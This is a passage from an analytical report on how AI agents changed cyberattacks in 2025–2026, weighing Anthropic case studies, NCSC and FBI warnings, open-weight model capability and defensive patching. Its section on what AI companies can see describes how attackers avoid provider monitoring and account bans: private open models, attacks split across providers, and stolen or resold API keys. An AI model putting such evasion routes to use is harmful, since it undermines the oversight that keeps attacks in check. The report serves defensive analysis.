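Most of these attackers used AI to build and disguise their tools, and only 54 used it to spread through a network. That is surprising, because AI agents do this so well in tests. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the period covered ended a month before any model completed the AI Security Institute's simulated company attack. Many of the account holders may also never have got into a network, or may have used another company's model once inside.

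The uses of AI were becoming more serious. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The score measures how worrying a case is, so a high score doesn't mean the attack worked.

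Small changes in particular techniques also suggest that attackers were starting to use AI more during intrusions and less in preparation for them. Searching for accounts on a victim's systems became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while tool development fell by 12%.

A user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, with a correlation of 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match. Guru and colleagues also saw more people with low or moderate skill using AI in live operations. This matters for L because AI useful only to experts would bring in few newcomers.

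Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing. Their sample can't establish that, because they chose accounts they had enough detail about, and a company that improves its monitoring will find more attackers even if their number hasn't changed.

### Are there more attacks?

The evidence for a rise in attacks was weak until the autumn of 2026. Mandiant concluded that the breaches of 2025 were not the direct result of AI, and Sophos found little sign of AI in its cases. On 22 September 2026, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

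Two months later, however, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the attackers were directing AI agents with software originally designed for red teams. They combined it with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

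The NCSC said none of the weaknesses involved were new. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run.

If attacks rose without new kinds of weakness, the vulnerable organisations were probably there all along, and the labour of examining each one closely enough to find its particular mistake most likely kept attackers away. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an agent can find in minutes. Finding the key also gives the attacker a usable foothold, so the agent raises A as well as L, and the two limits are harder to separate here than in the formula.

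The NCSC's observation is limited evidence because it includes no numbers, and more attacks don't necessarily mean more successful ones. The agents are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now, but the NCSC warns that later tools may be stealthier.

In *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a note on recent leaks of personal data, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission counts the reports it received from companies about unauthorised access.

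| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October (first 16 days) | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about five times the rate in September and nine times the rate in spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) compares the total of 2,094 since April with 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year. The count leaves out companies that report through other government bodies, including many in finance and telecoms.

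But the number of reports can differ from the number of attacks. When a company gives personal data to a contractor and intruders break into the contractor, the two may both report the break-in. Companies also have to report possible leaks, not just confirmed ones.

*Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a news report by Jiji Press, describes a November attack that breached a single supplier, Plaid, and affected about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the Commission received from April to mid-October. The attack came too late to explain October's jump, but breaches at other suppliers could explain part of it.

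Even so, some of the increase is probably real. A survey by MM Research Institute, a private firm, counted 237 breaches in Japan in November, so it evidently didn't count every affected company separately. Fifty-two of them were at providers of cloud services for businesses, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer. Attackers seem to be breaking into more suppliers, and each of these breaches can affect many other companies.

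The evidence linking the rise to AI is weaker than the evidence for the rise itself. Nippon.com's staff write only that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve AI tools, and the Commission's counts don't separate those cases from the rest. The rise in Japan coincides with the one in Britain, but attackers could also have been using flaws that the record number of patches had made public.

The FBI also warned on 5 December 2026 of AI-enabled campaigns that had targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

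The FBI sees a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, 2026). ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that people still pick the targets and supervise the agents, and that the FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents. The warning therefore confirms that such campaigns are happening but doesn't show how common they are.

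The FBI's warning focuses on ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for security testing that attackers were misusing within weeks of its release in July 2026. ARTEX disappeared from GitHub, a site for sharing code, on 8 October. ThreatRoundup reports that a search of data from 1 June to 24 November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so this isn't a count of attackers, but it suggests that the tool spread quickly and that removing the original copy did little to stop people from getting it.

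Security companies also disagree about how much has changed. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that some can't keep up with the rise in attacks, which they attribute to AI, while others dispute this.

Mandiant's conclusion about 2025 can be right even if AI caused much of the rise in late 2026, because the models improved greatly in between and free tools for directing them became widely available. It would therefore be a mistake to judge the recent warnings by the 2025 data, or the reverse.

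### What AI companies can and can't see

AI companies have the most detailed evidence about how attackers use AI, because their logs record what users ask a model to do. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic could see how long the AI worked and when people stepped in. An investigator with access only to a victim's machines would struggle to reconstruct that.

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes three gaps in AI companies' logs. An attacker who runs an open model on private computers leaves no record with any AI company. One who splits an attack between several companies' models leaves each company with a record of only part of it. When an attacker uses stolen access, the activity appears under a legitimate customer's name.

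The essay predicts that attackers will leave commercial services once open models are nearly as cost-effective or safeguards become too restrictive. Some evidently already have. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike, which is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, said that older open models with weak safeguards worked well enough for many of them (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, a person picked the target and asked for a way in, and an AI agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

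Incident responders, by contrast, can see what happened in the victim's network, but usually not what the attacker asked an AI model to do. Very fast activity can suggest an agent, but an ordinary script can be fast too. Mandiant and Sophos may therefore have missed some uses of AI in 2025, especially in work that attackers did before an intrusion, such as writing malware. Many incidents also never reach an investigator. The essay cites a US Department of Justice estimate that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement.

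AI companies publish only some of the cases they detect. Anthropic says that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Published cases probably overstate what most attackers achieve with AI, because a failed attempt by an unskilled user rarely makes an interesting case study. They also leave out anyone careful enough to avoid detection. The hacktivist's 14 successes out of 42 targets show what one determined person could do, but they can't be used to predict other attackers' success rates.

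Combining both kinds of evidence would help. Google already compares the logs of its Gemini models with forensic data from real incidents, which lets it see both what an attacker asked for and what happened to the victim. Investigators can't do this when the attacker runs an open model privately, unless they obtain the attacker's machines.

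## Which limits do many agents working in parallel loosen?

In the published cases, one person or a small group used AI agents to attack dozens of organisations at once. Agents working in parallel mainly increase L, the number of intrusions attackers can staff. How many more campaigns succeed depends on the other limits.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that in one month a country's criminals can staff 40 intrusions, have 60 usable footholds, succeed in 25% of their attempts and can make money from up to 12 successes. These numbers are invented for illustration.

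| Situation | L | A | s | M | Attempts | Completed campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 40 | 60 | 25% | 12 | 40 | 10 |
| Ten times the labour | 400 | 60 | 25% | 12 | 60 | 12 |
| Ten times the labour, but more conspicuous | 400 | 60 | 15% | 12 | 60 | 9 |
| Ten times the labour and access, no limit on profit | 400 | 600 | 25% | – | 400 | 100 |

Before the criminals have agents, labour limits them to 40 attempts, 10 of which become completed campaigns. With ten times the labour, they run out of footholds after 60 attempts. At the same success rate of one in four, they would complete 15 campaigns, but they can make money from only 12. They need only 48 attempts to complete 12, so most of the extra labour is wasted.

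If the agents are also more conspicuous and s falls to 15%, the criminals complete 9 campaigns, fewer than the 10 they completed without agents. They would need a success rate of about 17% (10 divided by 60) to match that number. Defenders still have more work, because they have to deal with 51 failed intrusions instead of 30.

Ten times the labour produces ten times as many campaigns only in the last row, where access grows as much as labour and the criminals can profit from every success.

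### Labour: how much still needs a person

Running more agents in parallel lets an attacker take on more victims, but it can't shorten a single intrusion much if each step depends on the one before. Faster agents help in a different way, since they may finish an intrusion before defenders react.

Anthropic describes how the Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 used a lead agent to split up jobs and give them to many other agents at once. The system saved target lists, stolen logins and instructions between sessions, so nobody had to remember where each intrusion stood. Assigning jobs and keeping track of them was a large part of what managers did at Conti and Black Basta, and they often did it badly.

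CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* describes a Russian-speaking attacker who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls between 11 January and 18 February 2026, or about 15 a day. The attacker used several companies' AI models and no zero-days. According to The Hacker News (2026), Amazon investigated the campaign and thinks it was run by one person or a small group, and that an attack on this scale would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team.

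People's time still sets a ceiling:

most intrusions per month = H / h

Here H is the hours the people in charge can work in a month, and h is the hours of their attention each intrusion needs. A manager who works 160 hours a month and spends four hours on each intrusion can handle 40. To handle 400, the manager would have to spend only 24 minutes on each, no matter how many agents are available.

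In some cases h is still high. *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) reports that attackers used more than 1,000 prompts to guide AI models in a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. At a minute each, the prompts alone would take about 17 hours. But Anthropic found agents that attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days with little supervision.

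Agents need less supervision when they can tell whether a step has worked. Dave Chismon of the NCSC points out that attackers often get a clear signal, because an exploit either works or it doesn't (Martin). An agent will find it harder to tell whether a stolen file is worth a ransom, or whether attacking a particular victim would attract too much police attention. People still make these judgements in the published cases, and the work will pile up if agents produce more results, especially if some are false.

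Even so, parallel agents loosen the limit on labour more than any other. They can also work at night and at weekends, which Conti's overworked intruders struggled to do.

### Access: a bigger haul from a limited pool

Searching for footholds is easy to divide among many machines. Anthropic reports that a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used software to search them for passwords and keys developers had left inside. This search and a second one, which collected GitHub access tokens, supplied the logins used in most of the affiliate's confirmed breaches. Much of this is ordinary automation, but agents can then work out what each key gives access to.

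Doubling the number of searchers doesn't double what they find, though, because they often find the same things. Suppose each independent search has a 10% chance of finding any given foothold. One search finds 10% of the footholds, ten find about 65%, and fifty find more than 99%. Fifty searches therefore find only about 50% more footholds than ten do. Attackers who compete for the same weak companies face the same problem.

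So agents could cause a surge in attacks that later subsides. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames the coming rise in attacks on weaknesses that organisations have "tolerated for far too long" (The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026)). Those weaknesses have accumulated over many years. Once attackers have exploited them or defenders have fixed them, attackers will depend on how quickly new ones appear.

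New vulnerabilities may keep appearing quickly for some time. In a speech reported by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Horne noted that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in a single month. Each patch protects the organisations that install it, but it can also show attackers where to look in unpatched systems.

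AI may also improve the attempts. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank CSIS, cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times as likely to click on phishing emails written by AI as on traditional ones. The Black Basta member whose 700,000 spam messages brought in little would have gained more from that higher click rate than from sending another 700,000. But email filters still block many messages, and a click alone does not give an attacker a foothold.

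Parallel agents therefore loosen the limit on access a good deal for criminals who will take any victim. They help much less when an attacker needs to get into one particular organisation, because footholds elsewhere are no substitute.

### Detection: one mistake in many places

Attackers who run many similar intrusions at once give defenders more chances to spot the pattern. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, who found an attack that worked on an AI company and repeated it, with small changes each time, against about thirty others in roughly four days.

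If each of 30 targets has an independent 5% chance of noticing the attack in time to warn the rest, the chance that at least one will do so is about 79%, compared with 5% for a single target. The attacker's speed partly offsets the added risk of attacking so many at once, because four days is not long to investigate an intrusion, describe it and get other companies to act.

Agents used by different attackers may also behave similarly. Several of the groups Anthropic investigated used the same publicly available attack software or versions of it. In the study by Yu and colleagues, AI also made the testers' ways of getting in more similar. If real attackers converge in this way, defenders could disrupt many unrelated campaigns by fixing one weakness or learning to recognise one pattern.

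Two things could push s in the other direction. Many simultaneous intrusions can overwhelm the people who respond to them, and some security companies were already turning clients away in late 2026. CSIS also warns that AI makes attackers' code more alike and removes language clues, so it is harder to work out who was behind an attack. Although similar code helps defenders recognise attacks, it could make it harder for police to find the attackers, which would weaken the thermostatic effect of arrests and sanctions.

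Nobody has measured the net effect, and the 15% in the example is a guess. Extra noise may not lower s at all for organisations that have no one watching their networks.

### Network design: easier to skip than to beat

Several agents can search different parts of one network at the same time, which shortens the time it takes to find a forgotten password or an account with too much access. They still can't use a route that doesn't exist, and they have to wait for each other when one step needs something from another, such as a login.

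Attackers with many victims have less reason to persist with a difficult one. In the FortiGate campaign, the attacker took over the central account systems of several organisations and targeted their backups, probably in preparation for ransomware. When a network was well defended, the attacker moved on to an easier one, according to The Hacker News. The published figures don't show how many of the 600 firewalls led to a serious breach, but getting past the firewall was evidently often not enough to cause one.

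Good design therefore still protects the organisations that have it, but it may do less to lower the total number of attacks. A gang of people that wastes a week on a hard network has less time for other victims, whereas if one of a hundred agents gets stuck, the other 99 can keep attacking other networks.

Hardening a network doesn't guarantee its security either, as a test of OpenAI's models on the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range showed. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic standards. It also warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

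Companies that share a supplier can lose much of the benefit of their own design. After breaking into one online software supplier, a ShinyHunters affiliate used agents to collect login tokens for more than 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours. The agents did nearly all of this work, which suited them because the break-in gave access to many similar accounts.

### Profit: more victims, but no more willing to pay

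Anthropic concludes that AI cuts attackers' costs but leaves payoffs "largely unchanged," and this applies even more to parallel attacks. Stealing ten times as many databases doesn't make any victim more willing to pay. GTG-50020 sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from one victim for about 26 gigabytes of data, but Anthropic doesn't report a payment.

Payment could even become harder to get, because paying one gang doesn't keep the others quiet if several have stolen the same company's data. A large increase in stolen records for sale should also lower their price. These predictions come from basic economics, and the available payment data don't yet cover enough of the recent rise in attacks to test them.

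Some criminals don't need the victim to agree to a payment. North Korea's fraudulent IT workers earn salaries, and CSIS reports that AI tools help them hold three or four jobs at once. Each job they work in parallel adds another salary until the employer notices the fraud.

Spies may gain the most at this stage, because agents can divide up documents and read them in any order. GTG-10007 used 13 agents to collect public military and government material on a schedule, and software to summarise and score it. A person still has to decide what the results mean, but can start from a ranked list instead of 200,000 unread emails.

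The table gives a judgement on each limit for the three kinds of campaign. The evidence is strongest for labour and weakest for detection.

| Limit | Opportunistic crime | Extortion of chosen firms | State espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Loosens a lot | Loosens a lot, until managers run out of time | Loosens most for states with few skilled people |
| Access | Loosens, then victims run short | Loosens somewhat | Changes little for a specific target |
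| Detection | May tighten | May tighten | May tighten, and exposure costs more |
| Network design | Changes little, since attackers skip hard targets | Loosens somewhat | Loosens somewhat |
| Profit or use | Changes little | Changes little | Loosens a lot |

### Access to capable models

Attackers who replace people with agents have a new requirement, a model that does the work well enough and doesn't refuse it. In the formula, this requirement is part of L.

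Companies that run their own models can watch for misuse and ban accounts. A ban disrupts a parallel operation more than an attacker who uses AI occasionally, because it can stop every agent on the account at once. But bans don't always end an operation. Anthropic found attackers who moved their work onto access keys stolen from its customers, and one such key stayed in use for about three weeks. Stolen keys also let attackers run agents at someone else's expense.

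A criminal market now supplies this access, but buyers can't rely on it. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it called discounted access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic logins. The most capable models are even harder to get. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

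Cost is a weaker barrier. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run on Zero Energy, the 400 intrusions in the example would cost about $67,000. Mango, a manager at Conti, budgeted more than twice that to pay 81 people for one month. Real networks are often larger and better monitored than the test network, so the true cost could be much higher. Although these attacks are much cheaper than they used to be, their total cost still grows with every additional victim, so unlike spam they remain non-scalable in Herley's sense.

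Open-weight models, which attackers can run privately, remove the risk of a ban. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how far open models trail the best closed ones. The best open model at the time was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

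On the 32-step simulated company attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 on average, then stalled. AISI considers the result for long attacks less certain because it rests on fewer tests. For parallel work, the gap matters most in long attacks, since an agent that gets stuck needs a person's help.

AISI estimates that a full-length run on that range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as GLM-5.2, and the lower price saves little if someone has to finish the job by hand after a failed run.

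GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, they would match it between March and June 2027. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC expects open models to reach comparable capability during 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models have made since April 2026.

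Once developers publish a model's weights, they can't withdraw it, monitor its use or ban anyone. Model access is therefore likely to limit attackers only temporarily at any given level of skill. Access already matters little for easy targets, since CrowdStrike has found that older open models work well enough for many attackers.

### More efficient or more effective?

Analysts disagree about how much this will change. Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy at Georgia Tech, argues that automation makes attackers more efficient but not necessarily more effective. In his view, attackers rely on deception and defenders on detection, and AI is better at detection. He expects attackers to gain least against large, well-defended organisations, and calls the resulting advantage for defenders the "Automation Gap". He thinks automation would greatly help criminals who target poorly protected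 victims.

His examples include the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, which failed against most of its roughly 30 targets. In the Mexican case, the attackers took 150 gigabytes of data with AI's help, but a month earlier another group had taken more than 15 times as much without it. AI therefore wasn't necessary for a large theft, but we can't tell how much it helped because nobody knows how many people or hours each theft took.

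In the formula, efficiency raises L and effectiveness raises s. A spy who needs one particular ministry's files cares mostly about s and has little use for a campaign that fails against most targets. A criminal who will take any victim would rather have five successes in 30 attempts than one in two. Efficiency is enough for that criminal as long as footholds and paying victims don't run out.

Evidence from late 2026 supports Maschmeyer's view of crime. The NCSC found that the agents behind the autumn's attacks were noisy and exploited familiar weaknesses, and evasion was the weakest skill in Irregular's tests. His view of advanced attackers has less support. He thought AI's difficulty with original work came from the basic design of language models, but the Astra models did original research on Zero Energy. The Russian-linked espionage group in Anthropic's cases also used AI throughout its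 operations with some success, though we don't know whether it would have done better by hand.

He also made his prediction conditional on organisations patching faster. Verizon's 43-day median suggests that many have a long way to go.

CSIS similarly concludes that AI adds "speed, volume, and noise" to familiar attack methods. It cites CrowdStrike's figure of an 89% rise in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries from 2024 to 2025. The count of such attacks can rise just because existing attackers start using AI, so the figure is weak evidence of a rise in total attacks.

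In the spring of 2026, CSIS called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational". That was reasonable then but is now out of date, because Anthropic has described several operations that ran with little supervision and the FBI has warned of largely automated campaigns. CSIS also cited CrowdStrike's view that moderately skilled groups would benefit most, because they know enough to check the AI's work. Anthropic's cases of the lone hacktivist and the undergraduates suggest that very small teams can benefit just as much, although none of these people was a complete beginner.

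Anthropic goes further, arguing that the main difference between criminals and state hackers is now intent rather than sophistication. Its cases show criminals and activists doing work that once needed a state's resources. But Anthropic chose those cases because they were notable, and skill was never the only difference. State hackers can wait years for a result, don't need a ransom and have little fear of arrest. Anthropic and CSIS agree that the methods were familiar, so they disagree less about what AI does than about how much it matters when many people can use those methods at once.

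The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not fundamentally change their goals. The agency considers it "highly likely" that by 2028 China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations, and that attackers will by then have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure (Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*). On the British government's standard scale, "highly likely" means roughly 80–90%.

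The ransomware forecast is a weak test of how much parallel agents matter, because a single attack would make it come true. Horne's warning that Britain could see an "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months is a better test. When he gave the warning on 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly found flaws, according to Martin. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

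That sequence supports those who expect wider change, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks succeeded. The NCSC's latest full count covers the year to 31 August 2026, ending just before the reported rise began. It includes 1,831 reports of attacks, 80 of which the NCSC rated nationally significant. If parallel agents are mostly adding attacks that do little harm, reports should grow much faster than serious incidents in the next count. If they are also making it easier to gain access and get past defences, both should rise sharply.

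## How does automation on the defender's side shift the limits?

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers. If they find and fix flaws first, attackers get fewer footholds (A in the formula). If they notice and shut out intruders sooner, a smaller share of intrusions succeeds (s). AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, lists three defensive uses: strengthening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. So far AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them, so fixing them is now a bottleneck for defenders.

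### Proving that software can't crash

The most thorough way to remove flaws is formal verification, which uses a mathematical proof, checked by another program, to establish how a program behaves on every possible input. Testing covers only the inputs someone tries. Formal verification used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are code that programmers reuse in other software. Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), they automatically converted each test into a formal statement,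 and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, too many for any person to read, but the checker rejects any faulty step, so people only have to check that Claude proved the right statements and that the assumptions are realistic.

The value of Claude's no-crash proofs depends heavily on their assumptions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover 239 entry points, about two per library, and hold for a simplified model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip. Far more real systems use x86 chips, which are harder to model. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented what he believes is the first published machine-checked proof that covers an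 x86 program running on Linux from start to finish. The proof covers only one program, but it suggests the choice of chip won't be an obstacle for long.

Proving that a program can't crash doesn't rule out flaws such as a missing permission check, which can let the wrong person in without causing a crash. Such proofs also don't stop attackers from using stolen passwords or deceiving employees, so they reduce only one part of A.

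Finding bugs while writing a proof may be the more immediate benefit, because the proof has to deal with every odd case. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had another Claude model, Opus 5.5, do similar work on CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. With 16% of the work done, they had 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

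### More flaws than people can fix

A bug report protects users only once someone fixes the bug. In spring 2026, Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to search 281 open-source projects for flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* gives the results as of 22 May.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates the model found | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
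| Confirmed as real | 1,726 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 1,596 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 |
| Fixed in the project's own code | 97 |

Maintainers had fixed only 6% of the flaws reported to them. They have probably fixed more since, but the backlog of unreviewed candidates is a bigger problem. No outsider had reviewed 21,119 of them, and if they were real at the same rate as the reviewed ones (91%), there would be about 19,000 more flaws to fix. The true number may be lower, since reviewers could have started with the most convincing candidates. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* that Anthropic concluded verification, disclosure and patching were becoming the new bottleneck.

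The number of bug reports keeps growing, but maintainers aren't fixing bugs any faster. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that backlogs have forced some bug-reporting programmes to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Closing a programme spares maintainers some work but also gives outsiders less reason to report real flaws.

This complicates one advantage that the Golden Gate Institute for AI expects defenders to have. Software makers see their code before anyone else does, so a tool that finds bugs quickly lets them fix the bugs before release. That advantage applies to new code, but much of what AI found in 2026 was in software already in use, where a fix helps only the customers who install it. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) warned of a wave of patches for "decades of technical debt", meaning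 problems that developers had put off fixing. That wave has arrived, and Martin reports that Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update.

### Patching has been getting slower

Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with the flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited by attackers. The first two rows below come from CyberScoop, a security news site, and the third comes from CISO Platform, a site for security managers.

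| | Year before | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of these flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to fix one fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Flaws facing the median organisation | 11 | 16 |

Multiplying the first row by the third gives about 4.2 flaws fixed per organisation in both years. This is a rough calculation because it combines a median with an overall share, but it suggests that organisations fixed about as many flaws as before while the number to fix grew by almost half. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) repeats Verizon's description of "a treadmill picking up speed". Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied over a billion patching records for the study. According to CISO Platform, even organisations with strong patching programmes had 60–70% of these flaws open after a week.

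The data end in October 2025, before most of the AI-discovered flaws appeared. According to Help Net Security, exploiting flaws also overtook stolen credentials as the most common way for attackers to get in, for the first time in the report's 19 years. So patching was already falling behind when it began to matter most, and the record number of patches in 2026 has probably made the backlog worse.

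AI can write many patches quickly, but a customer's 43 days go to finding the affected machines, checking that the new version doesn't break anything and agreeing on a time to switch the system off. As an example of why defenders have to test, the Golden Gate Institute cites the faulty CrowdStrike update that caused IT outages around the world in July 2024. But attackers can exploit the unpatched flaw during the days spent on testing.

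### Why defenders hesitate to automate the response

Detection seems well suited to AI because people miss alerts when there are too many, as they did in CISA's tests. At CrowdStrike, software already does most of the sorting that reduces 14 million leads a day to about 100 customer notifications.

At that ratio, the sorting also has to be very accurate. If software wrongly passed on one lead in 10,000, it would produce 1,400 false alarms a day, 14 times the total number of notifications CrowdStrike sends. The Golden Gate Institute warns that a new AI tool can flood a security team with false alarms even if it flags suspicious activity without blocking it.

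A tool that does block things can do more damage. The institute imagines a security company that tests an AI system at Walmart for ten months and turns it on in November, only for the system to misclassify the Cyber Monday rush as an attack and block millions of customers. An attacker usually loses very little when a new tool fails.

Dave Chismon of the NCSC makes a similar argument in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). A defender's agent often lacks the clear signal of success that attackers' agents get. A quiet network may mean that the defence succeeded, that nobody attacked, or that the intruder is well hidden. Defenders also act on the systems they protect, so a firewall rule that breaks a business function can cause the disruption they wanted to prevent. Some boards would see little difference between such disruption and an attack. Chismon concludes that a person has to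 weigh each action and answer for it, and that organisations can't yet rely on AI agents to defend them.

The best measured result for automated defence comes from a simulation by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, in which AI defenders sharply reduced the attacker's success. The simulation doesn't test Chismon's objection, because a simulated network has no customers who could be locked out. A fair test would have to measure both the attacks the defenders stop and the disruption they cause.

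Some automatic responses are much safer than others, though. The NCSC suggests judging each one by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Cutting a single laptop off from the network for ten minutes affects one person, and staff can easily undo it. Shutting down the server that handles everyone's logins is much riskier. When the water utility's staff contained CISA's testers, they isolated individual computers, the kind of action a company could reasonably automate first.

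Britain's NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly reports that some of its AI agents would look for weaknesses while others defended against them, and that they might not need human intervention. In an article published while this work was under way, Chismon accepts that making autonomous defence safe enough to use is an unsolved problem.

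### Organisations that are slow to update

Murphy and Stone argue that most discussion of AI and security focuses on the wrong defender. A large technology company can use AI to search all its software for flaws, but trailing-edge organisations, with old software and few security staff, struggle even to install patches quickly. In the British survey they cite, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Companies tend to increase security spending only after an attack. They also rarely pay for the harm a breach causes their customers, so spending little can make financial sense.

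Better flaw-finding can make such a company worse off while making others safer. Murphy and Stone build on a 2019 paper by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which found that extra investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and the software's maker each independently find a share x of them, and the maker issues a fix for every flaw it finds. Then

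usable flaws if the owner installs every fix at once = 100 × x × (1 − x)

usable flaws if the owner installs none = 100 × x

| Share each side finds | Owner installs every fix | Owner installs none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 |

When both sides find few flaws, the two owners are almost equally exposed, which fits Murphy and Stone's view that neglecting security used to be a reasonable gamble. As both sides improve, the owner who patches goes through a dangerous period but ends up no worse off than before, while the other owner has ten times as many flaws that attackers can use. The example leaves out the flaws that new code brings and assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the owner who patches.

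Murphy and Stone add that catching up with today's best defenders won't be enough, because attackers will also develop exploits sooner.

The reports from late 2026 mostly support them. The NCSC found attackers using agents to exploit familiar weaknesses. Criminals were misusing the ARTEX tool within weeks of its release, less time than the median organisation takes to install an important patch. This supports the Golden Gate Institute's point that attackers can adopt new tools at once and that the fastest of them can go after the slowest defenders. The institute notes that the world spends much more on defence than on attack, but that doesn't help a small firm if most of the money protects someone else.

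But slow organisations aren't the only victims. Attackers reportedly used ARTEX against the European Commission in October, according to Martin, and breaches at software suppliers have exposed customers regardless of how quickly they patched. Some small firms also gain from AI without doing anything, because the large cloud company that hosts their email and accounts fixes the flaws for them. Murphy and Stone accept that some security spending benefits customers in this way, but say that many customers still run enough of their own software to need their own protection.

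### What the NCSC advises

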